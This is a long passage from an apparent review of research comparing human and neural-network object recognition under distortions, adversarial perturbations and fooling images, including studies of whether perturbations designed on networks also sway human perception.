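RMS change is a poor guide to the damage done by lowering contrast. Lowering contrast to 5% moves a photograph 95% of the way to uniform grey, and lowering it to 3% moves it 97% of the way, so the two changes are almost the same size. But the image at 3% contrast has 40% less signal than the one at 5%, and its whole range from darkest to brightest possible pixel spans only 8 grey levels.

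In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues extended the comparison to twelve distortions and newer networks. People did slightly better than the networks on low contrast, and better by a larger margin on noise, blur and rotation. They were also well ahead on eidolons, computer-generated distortions that scramble an image somewhat as peripheral vision does. In the 2017 tests, people scored 75.3% on one medium-strength eidolon, while the networks scored 38.3% on average. Hardly anyone has seen an eidolon before, so familiarity can't explain why people do well on them.

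Switching to greyscale lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points for people and about 5 for the 2017 networks. Delorme, Richard and Fabre-Thorpe (2000), cited by Geirhos and colleagues, tested people and monkeys and concluded that very rapid categorisation of natural scenes does not rely on colour. Removing colour is mild damage, however, so this finding doesn't show how much noise or blur a monkey can tolerate.

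### Networks trained on noise

To test whether the networks had failed because they had never seen noisy images, Geirhos and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard design, from scratch on distorted photographs. Each copy beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on, so nothing about the design prevents a network from recognising objects through heavy noise.

Training on one kind of noise hardly helped networks recognize images with another. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to chance on uniform noise, and the reverse was also true, although the two look much alike to people. Networks trained on eight kinds of image at once, with one of the two noise types left out, did well on everything they had trained on but scored only 11% to 14% on the missing noise. Chance is about 6%, and a network trained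 on that noise scored above 70%.

In 2018, humans therefore outperformed machines mainly on types of damage the machines had not been trained on. A score on noisy images means little unless we know whether the system has practised on noise. Researchers cannot fully control earlier exposure in people, who have all seen rain, fog and bad television reception.

### More data, and the end of the human lead

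By 2021 many networks had been trained on far more than ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks with 90 people on seventeen sets of altered images. People again saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.9% accuracy. The same design reached 67.7% when its training included 940 million images from the web. The most accurate network, Noisy Student, was trained on 300 million images and averaged 82.9%, well above the human average.

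The best networks outperformed people on twelve of the seventeen sets, including noise and low contrast. People did better on blur, sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The short viewing time may have lowered people's accuracy, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge.

Adversarial training did not help against this kind of damage. Among five ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the L2 budget of their adversarial training, average accuracy was 54.5% with a budget of 0 and 50.1% with a budget of 5. Rotating images by 90 degrees hurt the networks trained with large budgets especially badly. A network can become more resistant to the worst small perturbations while losing some resistance to large random damage.

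### Damage that the internet does not contain

The web is full of blurry, grainy and badly compressed pictures, so a network trained on it has practised on the classic distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore devised six distortions that are very unlikely to occur online:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and pulls its colour channels apart.
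- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent strokes.
- Stickers pastes on hundreds of small patches from other photographs.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with circles, squares and stars.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion came in five strengths, the weakest barely affecting recognition and the strongest making it almost impossible. The researchers tested 58 vision networks, two vision-language models (which take both images and text) and 19 people. The people again chose among sixteen categories, but saw each image for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the earlier experiments. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths.

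| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best vision network | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |

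The best networks beat the average person on all six distortions. The best person beat them on mosaics, roughly matched them on glitched images, and beat every network on the strongest version of vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best networks were far ahead of the best person. Choosing the best network separately for each distortion favors the networks a little, but EVA-G alone averaged 67.5% over all six, against 55.2% for the best human scores.

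GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than the average person on mosaics and glitched images but better on the three distortions in the lower half of the table. Both models date from 2024 and several generations have followed, so current vision-language models would probably score higher.

Some of these wins may depend little on seeing the object. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of it, and Li and colleagues think the networks then rely on the background still visible. For example, a network could be marked correct for answering "boat" based only on the surrounding water.

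Vision-language models can also give correct answers that don't depend on the picture. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a question that Qwen-7B answered correctly at every level of blur. The numbers it read off the image changed as the blur increased, but it kept giving the same correct difference between them. Steady accuracy under heavy blur can therefore mean that a model is not relying on the image. This is less of a worry in the sixteen-category task, where the question is always the same and gives no clue to the answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (2025) found that, for models that write captions, good scores on clean images don't guarantee good scores on damaged ones.

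The weakest luminance checkerboard changes pixel values by a nominal 50 grey levels, yet one large network, trained without these distortions, classified 99.7% of those images correctly. Under adversarial attack, changes of 4 grey levels, less than a twelfth as large, make even the most robust networks misclassify over a third of images, though with 1,000 categories instead of sixteen. The networks' new lead over people is limited to damage that nobody designed to fool them.

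### Equal scores, different mistakes

Two systems can have the same accuracy but fail on different images. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a measure of this overlap called error consistency. It counts the images that both systems get right or both get wrong, then corrects for the agreement expected by chance from their accuracies.

If the systems have accuracies p and q and their errors are unrelated, the expected share of agreement is

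c_exp = p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With c_obs as the observed share, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A value of 1 means that both systems fail on exactly the same images, 0 means that their failures overlap as much as expected by chance, and negative values mean that they overlap less than that.

Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. By chance they should agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of them. If both are right on 66 images and both wrong on 6, they agree on 72%, and κ is 0.04/0.32, or about 0.13. Two people who also score 80 each but share 12 of their 20 errors agree on 84% of the images, which gives a κ of 0.5. The network is as accurate as the people, but most of its errors are on different images from the person's.

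The measure has two limitations. It ignores what the wrong answers were, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a network that calls it a truck count as agreeing. And κ can't reach 1 if the accuracies differ. With accuracies of 90% and 60%, κ is at most 0.29, even if the better system fails only on images where the worse one also fails. A network that far outperforms people will therefore score low on consistency almost regardless of which images it gets wrong.

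In their first measurements, Geirhos and colleagues found that standard networks agreed with one another more than people did. Agreement between networks and people was close to zero on line drawings and on images with conflicting shape and texture. In the 2021 tests the values, averaged over all seventeen sets, were as follows:

| Network | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
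| Noisy Student (300 million images) | 82.9% | 0.17 |
| CLIP (400 million images with captions) | 70.8% | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training at L2 budget 5 | 50.1% | 0.24 |

The most accurate network's errors were less human-like than an ordinary ResNet-50's. Adversarial training made errors slightly more human-like but lowered accuracy. CLIP's errors agreed most with people's, but much less than two people's errors agree with each other. For comparison, the errors of ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two quite different designs trained on the same photographs, agreed with a κ of 0.74 on sketches.

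On the five image sets where people still outperformed networks, including blur, more accurate networks also made more human-like errors. They did not on the other twelve, which included noise. As networks got better at blurred images, they seem to have become more like people, at least up to the accuracy they had reached.

For the newer distortions, Li and colleagues report that no network's consistency with people exceeded 0.45, and they conclude that the best networks use different strategies from people. They are probably right, but we can't tell from their data how large the gap is, because each participant saw a different set of images and the study therefore couldn't measure how well two people agree. Still, Wichmann and Geirhos are right that agreement on individual images is a much stricter test of a model of human vision than overall accuracy, and no network has come close to passing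 it on these distortions.

### When human recognition collapses at once

Averaged over many images, human accuracy declines smoothly as damage increases, but on a single image it can drop suddenly. The best-known evidence of such drops comes from an experiment by Ullman, Assif, Fetaya and Harari (2016). Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) describe that experiment and partly repeat it with a network in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*.

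Ullman and colleagues started with a photograph that people recognised and repeatedly cropped it slightly or reduced its resolution until more than half of viewers failed to recognise it. The last version that people could still recognise is called a minimal recognisable image. The recognition gap is the difference in recognition rate between this image and the next, unrecognisable version. For people, the gap averaged 0.71, or 71 percentage points, so one more small crop or loss of resolution stopped most viewers from recognising the image.

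The computer vision systems of the time had an average gap of only 0.14 on the same pairs of images. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision relies on features and processes that the machines lacked. Funke and colleagues objected that the comparison was lopsided, because people's failures had determined which images were used. They ran the same kind of search on a network, cropping and shrinking each image until the network failed. On the original photographs, the network's gap was 0.99. This gap is a drop in the probability the network assigns to the correct category, whereas the human gap is a drop in the share of viewers who answer correctly, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Funke and colleagues also discuss a 2019 study by Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix, in which people showed only a small gap on fragile images that a machine search had selected.

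Recognition thus fails suddenly in both people and networks, but at different points. The average curves can still be smooth because each image has its own breaking point, and averaging spreads the sudden drops over a range of damage strengths. A person who gets 75% of noisy images right may be near the breaking point on some of them and far from it on others.

Ullman and colleagues' minimal images show that a search guided by people's answers, using only cropping and shrinking, can find steps that hurt recognition far more than typical damage of the same kind. They don't show that people are vulnerable to tiny pixel changes, because cropping an image and showing the remainder at a new size or position can change most of its pixel values. The L2 distance may therefore be large even if the two versions look alike.

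## Do perturbations designed to fool ordinary networks also influence people?

Perturbations designed to fool standard networks also influence people, but far less than they influence other networks, and usually too little to change the category people report. The first experiments to try a gradient-based search on people used these perturbations. Such a search covers far more image changes than cropping and shrinking do.

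### A brief glimpse of a perturbed photograph

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used photographs from three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph, they searched for a perturbation that made ten standard networks all classify it as the other category in the pair. They used several networks because a perturbation that fools many of them is more likely to fool one not used in the search, and perhaps also a person.

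They also put a model of the retina in front of each network. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so someone looking at the middle of an image misses fine detail at its edge. The added layer blurred each part of the image according to its distance from the centre, based on measurements of macaque vision, the size of the screen and how far away viewers sat. This kept the search from relying on detail that viewers would miss.

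Each pixel value could change by up to 32 grey levels, eight times the cap that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, so the RMS change was also at most 32. Viewers could see that something had been added. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of high-contrast random patterns, and then pressed a button to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". People make mistakes at such short exposures even on unaltered photographs, so a small effect can show up as a change in the error rate.

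People made more mistakes on the perturbed photographs. But any strong noise makes a briefly glimpsed image harder to recognise, so the experiment included two controls for this.

For the first, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. A flipped perturbation is just as large and has the same mix of coarse and fine detail, but it no longer lines up with the photograph. On two networks outside the original ten, flipped perturbations succeeded on at most 1.5% of images, while upright ones succeeded on 57% to 89%. People also did worse with the upright version, which should not have happened if noise alone explained their errors. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed these data and put the increase in the error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points.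 The effect did not appear in everyone. Elsayed and colleagues found lower accuracy with the upright perturbation in 61 of 91 sets of results. Many viewers contributed more than one set because they took part with more than one pair of categories.

The flipped control does not rule out the possibility that an upright perturbation covers the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, while a flipped one covers something less important. The second control addresses this by leaving the true category off the list of answers. For example, a viewer might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Hiding parts of the aeroplane gives no reason to prefer either answer, and any general tendency to answer "dog" cancels out because half of the images were perturbed towards "cat". People still chose the targeted category more than half of the time in all three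 pairs, with a slightly larger budget of 40 grey levels. The bias was significant among the fastest answers but not the slowest, so people were probably not studying the odd textures to work out a reply.

So the perturbations contain something that pushes people towards the targeted category. Elsayed and colleagues did not test what it is, but they noticed that the perturbations broke up some edges, strengthened others, and changed textures.

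People with unlimited time generally still reported the original category, and the researchers used this to judge that the correct answer had not changed. They suggest two explanations for why time helps. Feedback within the brain may make people more robust once it has time to work. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that cannot be found using a network without feedback.

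A later test suggests that limited time may matter less. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task online with 50 people and no time limit, and the error rate was still 13.5% with the adversarial perturbation, compared with 8.9% in the control condition. They suspect that part of the effect in both versions of the task comes from perturbations hiding important details. If they are right, the original effect of 4 to 9 percentage points overstates how far people follow the networks towards the wrong category.

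### Which of these two looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues, who included most of the earlier researchers, then tested for an effect with much smaller perturbations and no time pressure. They showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, each with a different perturbation, and asked a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions showed the same object, so the object could not determine the answer. Each pixel value could change by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels, so the RMS change could not exceed that limit either. They generated the perturbations using an ensemble of six standard networks.

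They ran three experiments of this kind, each with nearly 400 people who made 96 choices. The experiments differed in what the two versions were:

- In one, the photograph already showed the category in question. One version looked more like a cat to the networks and the other less. The question is natural, but people might simply have chosen the sharper version.
- In another, the photograph showed something else. One version was perturbed towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right. This matches the two perturbations closely, and unlike the earlier flip it doesn't turn any cat-like pattern upside down. The unmirrored perturbation did distort the image more visibly, but a further test indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.
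- In the last, one version was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards, say, "truck". The researchers asked some of the time which looked more like a cat and some of the time which looked more like a truck. Someone who just preferred the cleaner image would pick the same one both times, but people's choices shifted with the question. The weakness is that the question is odd when both images show an omelette.

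People chose the predicted image more often than chance, by an average across the four budgets of 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points in the other two. The bias grew with the budget and appeared for every category tested. Even at a budget of 2 grey levels, it was statistically reliable in all three experiments.

At that smallest budget, people in the cat-or-truck experiment chose the predicted image on 52% of trials, against 50% by chance. A network that wasn't used to design the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. The comparison is fairly even, because the perturbations were designed using other networks and had to transfer to both the people and this one. Someone who followed the perturbation on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest would score 52%, while a score of 85.3% requires following it on about 71%. The human bias would change about two of 96 choices.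 Lapses of attention pull human scores towards 50%, but the researchers consider the effect minor and excluded people who failed trials with an obvious answer.

The 52% is strong evidence that people are sensitive to some of what drives the networks, even though the perturbations look like meaningless noise. Whether an image swayed people was also weakly correlated (0.13 to 0.29) with whether it swayed the held-out network.

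But a bias in this task is much weaker evidence of vulnerability than a change in the category people report. When two images are otherwise the same, even the slightest sensitivity to the difference will push choices away from 50%. A person can pick the more cat-like of two omelettes while being certain that both are omelettes. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify perturbed images shown one at a time, they made relatively few errors, even with perturbations of 16 grey levels.

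The side-by-side experiments don't refute the crocodile conjecture of Wichmann and Geirhos. The conjecture concerns a perturbation budget of about 2.5 grey levels, close to the smallest tested, but it predicts what people will answer when "banana" and "crocodile" are both available. In the experiments, people never had to choose between an image's true category and the targeted one.

The effect on people also depends on which networks the perturbations come from. Veerabadran and colleagues compared convolutional networks with networks that use self-attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly. They used each type to perturb the same photographs at 16 grey levels, then asked 396 people which version looked more like the target. People picked the self-attention version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. Its perturbations tended to follow the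 edges of objects, and the self-attention networks also relied somewhat more on shape in a separate test. This fits the evidence that people recognise objects largely by shape. Self-attention networks are also built less like the visual cortex than convolutional networks are, so the result counts against the idea that convolutional networks share these sensitivities with people because of their slight resemblance to the cortex.

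### Is the eye to blame?

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that the human effect might be small because of the limits of the eye, not because of how the brain recognises objects. Psychologists distinguish what a creature knows from what it shows in a test. Infants drop their toys without apparent concern, for instance, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they know something about gravity. Similarly, people might be able to use the patterns in adversarial perturbations if their eyes could resolve them. Some perturbations are too small to change any value on an ordinary display, so nobody could see them.

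Firestone's main example is the retina layer that Elsayed and colleagues added to their networks. In Firestone's reading, their perturbations influenced people because this layer filtered the networks' input roughly as a human eye would. Elsayed and colleagues also suspected that the layer was important, because a perturbed cat image looked less like a dog when they designed the perturbation without the layer. Veerabadran and colleagues later found that the layer was not essential, and they could not detect a reliable, strong increase in the human bias when they added it. The limits of human eyesight surely hide some perturbations from people, but adding an eye-like layer to the networks has not made people respond much more like networks.

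### Guessing what the machine saw

A separate line of research tests whether people can predict how a network will classify an image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, mostly used fooling images, which are abstract patterns that look like no particular object but that a network confidently assigns to a category. One is a golden blob that the network AlexNet classifies as a bagel. Fooling images have no original photograph from which to measure a distance, so the common scale does not apply. Zhou and Firestone also tested handwritten digits with some altered pixels, photographs with a small patch of visible noise near a corner, and computer-generated objects with misleading surface textures.

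In eight experiments with 1,800 people in total, Zhou and Firestone told most participants that a machine had named each image and asked them to guess its answer. In one version they simply asked "What is this?" Viewing time was unlimited. They mainly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and calculated how often people agreed with it on average. The two measures give very different impressions:

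| Images | Choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same 48 | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same 48 | 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same 48 | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 8 images like television static | Which of the 8 fits a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
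| 100 altered digits | 9 digits, original excluded | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 22 photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 106 textured objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

When people chose from 48 labels, Zhou and Firestone counted anyone who matched the network on at least two of the 48 images as above chance, along with half of those who matched it on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of participants guessing at random would pass this test. None of the 335 people tested matched the network on 24 or more images.

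The rows most relevant to perturbations are the digits and the patches. For the digits, agreement was barely above chance, even though people knew that the original digit was not an option. Agreement was much higher for the patches, but the perturbed pixels sometimes look like a miniature of the target category. Someone who sees a tiny jaguar in the corner of a photograph of a daisy can guess "jaguar" while still seeing a daisy.

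Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments with 200 people in each. They suspected that people were guessing from superficial features such as colour, so they offered wrong answers that shared those features. For an orange curve that the network called a volcano, the wrong answers were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. With such alternatives, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the wrong answers were chosen at random and 25% expected by chance. The choice of image mattered just as much. When the researchers used the fooling images that other people had rated least like their category, agreement dropped below chance, although the network was equally confident about them.

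They also produced images by starting from random noise and following a network's gradient until the network classified them with more than 99% confidence. People saw three of these images at a time and had to pick the one that matched a given category. Their accuracy was at chance, and no image was picked significantly more often than guessing would predict.

A final experiment used 20 fooling images on which at least nine of ten networks gave the same confident answer. People's agreement with the networks stayed about as low as before, and fell below chance when the wrong answers were tempting. This suggests that images that transfer well between networks do not transfer especially well to people. Any two networks agreed on more than 90% of these images, while a network and a person agreed on about 10%.

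### What remains of the dispute

The journal eLife published the reviews of this critique together with Dujmović and colleagues' replies. Firestone was one of the reviewers, and the comments defend the original paper at length. According to the comments, the paper aimed only to refute an earlier description of fooling images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". One comment compares this to testing a diet. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the diet isn't totally ineffective, even if nobody loses much.

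Dujmović and colleagues replied that the earlier researchers had only said that such images were possible, which is still true. They also pointed out that Zhou and Firestone had claimed more, writing of "surprisingly universal agreement" and of people appreciating deeper features in the images. The claim about deeper features rests on the experiment with the network's first and second choices. The network rated its first choice as almost certain, so its second was not necessarily a tempting alternative for a person.

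Both sides have a point about the tempting answers. The objection in the review is that people had selected these answers because they seemed to fit, so unsurprisingly other people liked them too. Low agreement in that condition shows only that people find other labels at least as good as the network's, not that the network's label fits badly. But the networks were confident with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, including the tempting ones. A network can settle on one label using the same features that only narrow the options to a handful for a person.

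The reviewers and the critics ended up agreeing more than their titles suggest. Dujmović and colleagues withdrew the phrase "statistically unsound" and accepted that average agreement was above chance in all of the original experiments. The reviewers accepted that people were at chance on the gradient-made images, though they attribute this to the limits of human eyesight. An earlier conference version of the critique was titled *Humans Cannot Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), but its abstract reports agreement ranging from well below to well above chance, depending on how the researchers chose the images and labels. People can therefore decipher some adversarial images but not others, and an average agreement figure mostly reflects the mix of the two.

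Even high agreement would not mean that the images fool people. Zhou and Firestone acknowledge that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A network that must pick a label cannot indicate the difference, and neither can a person in a forced-choice task. Participants in their study could see that the golden blob was more like a bagel than a pinwheel, but probably few of them thought they were looking at a bagel.

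### A poor stand-in for a person

Perturbations from standard networks thus contain a little information about their target categories that people can use. This information can slightly bias a choice between two nearly identical images, or cause a few more errors when people briefly see a strongly perturbed photograph. None of these experiments produced anything close to the wholesale change of category that the same perturbations cause in networks.

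The weak effect doesn't prove that people are very robust, and it gives no lower limit on the perturbation needed to change what a person sees. This is because standard networks may be poor surrogates for people, as they were for the adversarially trained networks in the experiments of Awad and colleagues. Two studies give some evidence for this. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared how well people and networks classified a set of heavily altered images. People's results correlated strongly with those of all the adversarially trained networks but only some of the standard ones. Gaziv and colleagues obtained much larger effects on people when they designed perturbations with adversarially trained networks.

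## Can better-designed perturbations change the category people see?

Perturbations can change the category people see if an adversarially trained network guides their design. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations designed this way, with an RMS change of 20 grey levels, made people abandon the original category about nine times out of ten. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. It is less clear whether these people were making a mistake or correctly describing an image that now showed a different animal.

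### Nine animals and four networks

Gaziv and colleagues used ImageNet photographs of dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. For each photograph, they ran PGD on ResNet-50, once to push its answer away from the correct category and once towards each of the other eight. They did this with a standard version of the network and three versions adversarially trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The perturbations that people saw had separate budgets of up to 50.

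The 119 participants did the experiment online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds without a mask, and participants then had unlimited time to click one of the nine categories.

People chose a wrong category 11.6% of the time on unaltered photographs. With random noise at an L2 budget of 30, they did so 13.4% of the time, according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Perturbations from the standard network also had very little effect. But with perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers did not match the original category.

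Targeted perturbations from the same network led people to choose the target category about 60% of the time. On unaltered photographs, people made errors 11.6% of the time, so each of the eight wrong categories would get about 1.5% of answers if those errors were spread evenly. This is a better baseline than the 11% expected from blind guessing, because people could see the photographs well.

Gaziv and colleagues also tried blending each photograph with a random photograph of the target category, up to the same budget, but this had almost no effect. A budget of 30 covers 23% of the typical distance between two photographs, so a dog blended with a cat is still 77% dog. The network-guided search often succeeded at less than half the distance at which a changed answer is guaranteed by the replacement argument.

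The perturbations also worked on other starting images. People chose the target 51% of the time when the photographs showed the same kinds of animal but came from a different source, 55% when they were arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% when the starting image was pure noise. The method also worked for new target animals, such as koalas and octopuses, though less well on average.

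None of this refutes the crocodile conjecture of Wichmann and Geirhos, because a budget of 30 allows an RMS change about eight times the conjecture's limit.

### Twice the strength, at any viewing time

Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second ResNet-50, which had the same adversarial training at a budget of 3. People needed about twice the perturbation strength to reach the same error rate as the network, so the measured difference between people and this kind of network is one of degree and fairly small.

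The twofold figure may well overstate people's advantage. The network that guided the search shared its design and training photographs with the second network, but not with people. A guiding network that resembled people more closely might find smaller perturbations that work on them, so the experiment shows only that people are at least this sensitive.

In a follow-up at a budget of 20, people made about as many errors after viewing the images for 800 milliseconds as after 100. By contrast, people who had unlimited time with the perturbations of Elsayed and colleagues, which came from standard networks, generally reported the original category. The effect of the newer perturbations evidently does not depend only on brief viewing, although the test stopped at 800 milliseconds.

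### Why resistance to small changes makes large ones meaningful

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) explain in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* why a network trained to ignore small changes can be used to find changes that matter to people. They use an artificial problem in which a classifier must predict whether a hidden label is +1 or −1.

The classifier receives one strong clue, which matches the label 95% of the time and is the opposite of the label otherwise. It also receives many weak clues, say 10,000. Each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.04 in the direction of the label. A single weak clue predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all 10,000 gives the right label more than 99% of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the weak clues.

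An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.08 reverses that average, and accuracy falls below 1%. Adversarial training against this attacker produces a classifier that uses the strong clue instead. It is right only 95% of the time, but the attacker must now shift the strong clue by more than 1 to change the answer.

In photographs, the weak clues would be faint patterns that people don't notice, and the strong ones would be visible features such as the shape of an ear. Once training has removed a network's dependence on the faint patterns, an attacker has to alter the visible features, and can use the gradient to do so. In real networks, Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people can see. When they ran PGD with budgets much larger than those used in training,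 images made with the adversarially trained networks often looked like examples of another category, while images made with standard networks looked like noisy versions of the originals.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) proves a related result for a simple classifier with two categories. Adversarial training aligns the classifier's gradient more closely with the line between the two categories' average examples. Following the gradient then moves an example towards a typical member of the other category.

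### Why a training budget of 3 worked best

The network trained at a budget of 1 had a much weaker effect on people than the one trained at 3. The network trained at 10 was nearly as effective as the one trained at 3, but needed somewhat larger perturbations.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation for why a moderate budget might be best. They assume that realistic images form a thin surface within the space of all pixel arrays. The gradient at any photograph then has two parts. One runs along the surface and turns the photograph into another realistic image. The other leads off the surface and adds something more like static. Because the two are at right angles,

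‖∇f‖² = ‖∇f_along‖² + ‖∇f_off‖²,

where f is the network's output for a category. Training for robustness puts pressure on both parts. But the network needs the part along the surface to tell categories apart, while it can lose the other part without becoming less accurate on real photographs. Moderate training therefore mainly removes the static. Stronger training also shrinks the useful part, and the network starts to ignore differences between categories.

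Experiments with small networks on CIFAR-10 fit this account. As training became stronger, the networks first became less sensitive to changes off the surface. Only later did they become less sensitive to changes along it, and accuracy then fell steeply. Srinivas and colleagues also compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, which generates realistic images from noise. The gradients were most similar at an intermediate training strength.

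This is a plausible reason for the advantage of 3 over 10, but the evidence is indirect. No people judged the gradients, and in networks trained on full-size ImageNet photographs, the similarity kept rising with training strength over the range tested. Gaziv and colleagues tried only three training budgets, so the best budget could be anywhere between 1 and 10.

### Does the perturbation simply draw another animal?

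When a perturbation makes people call an image of a dog a bird, it may simply have drawn a bird over the dog. If so, "bird" is the correct answer, and the experiment doesn't show a weakness in human vision.

The perturbation budget, an L2 norm of 30, is large enough to add a faint but clearly visible animal to the image. It could change 7,500 pixels by 51 grey levels in every colour, which is 15% of the image, or a square 87 pixels wide. Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used an adversarially trained network to generate pictures, fill in missing parts and turn one kind of object into another. They followed the gradient that raises the score of a chosen category, which is essentially how Gaziv and colleagues made their targeted perturbations.

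The blending control does not answer this objection. Blending in 23% of a real bird photograph is not enough to make people see a bird, so how the search distributes its perturbation budget clearly matters. But blending uses much of the budget on the background and on parts of the bird's body that hardly help anyone recognise it, whereas a painter would concentrate on the beak and the eye.

The images that started as noise support the objection. They contained no animal for people to misidentify, so the perturbation must have added something that resembled the target. The resemblance may have been slight, since Gaziv and colleagues admit that many of these images were unconvincing for some targets, and people had to choose something. The examples aimed at two categories at once, such as frog and bird, also support the objection. The researchers describe them as creative combinations of recognisable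 features from both animals, and note that the features are not simply placed side by side in different parts of the picture.

The viewing-time result also fits the idea that the image really does look like a bird, because a longer look should have helped if people had misread it.

The objection is probably right about much of what people saw. Gaziv and colleagues call the perturbations "wormholes", shortcuts between very different percepts, and suggest that they expose "bugs" in human vision. "Bugs" seems too strong, because a nine-way choice cannot show whether people still saw the dog. Asking people to describe the images freely, without a time limit, would be a better test. Whether "bird" is then an error depends on who decides the correct label, which a later section discusses.

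The result is still informative because researchers had assumed that human category reports were stable throughout this range, and it takes surprisingly little change to replace one animal with another. The objection also doesn't explain the twofold difference in strength. At some budgets the network has switched to another category while most people still report the original one. If people's answers define what the image shows, the network is wrong in those cases, even if the perturbation would depict the other category well at a larger budget.

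### Using the same method to help people

Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, instead used perturbations to make an image's true category easier to recognise. They adjusted each image along the gradient of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to raise the model's score for the correct category. In a test with sixteen kinds of animal, where each image appeared for 17 milliseconds, perturbations with an L2 budget of 20 raised people's accuracy from 75% to 84%. Three conventional tools that adjust contrast and lighting had no significant effect, although they changed the images more.

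The researchers then taught beginners to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of colon tissue. The L-WISE method enhances the training images, starting at an L2 budget of 8 and gradually reducing the enhancement to zero. It also starts with images that should be easy, judged by the network's score for the correct category. Everyone took the final test on randomly chosen, unaltered images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in that test. Guessing would give 25% with four categories and 50% with two.

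| Training images | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47 | 38 |
| Enhanced, with the enhancement fading | 58 | 45 |
| Enhanced, in shuffled order | 53 | 39 |
| Easy images first | 49 | 44 |
| The same easier selection, in shuffled order | 58 | 45 |
| Both aids (L-WISE) | 60 | 47 |

L-WISE also shortened training by 20% to 23% and improved results for colon tissue. Enhancing the images clearly helped by itself, as did showing easier images, but doing both did not give significantly higher accuracy than the better versions of either one alone.

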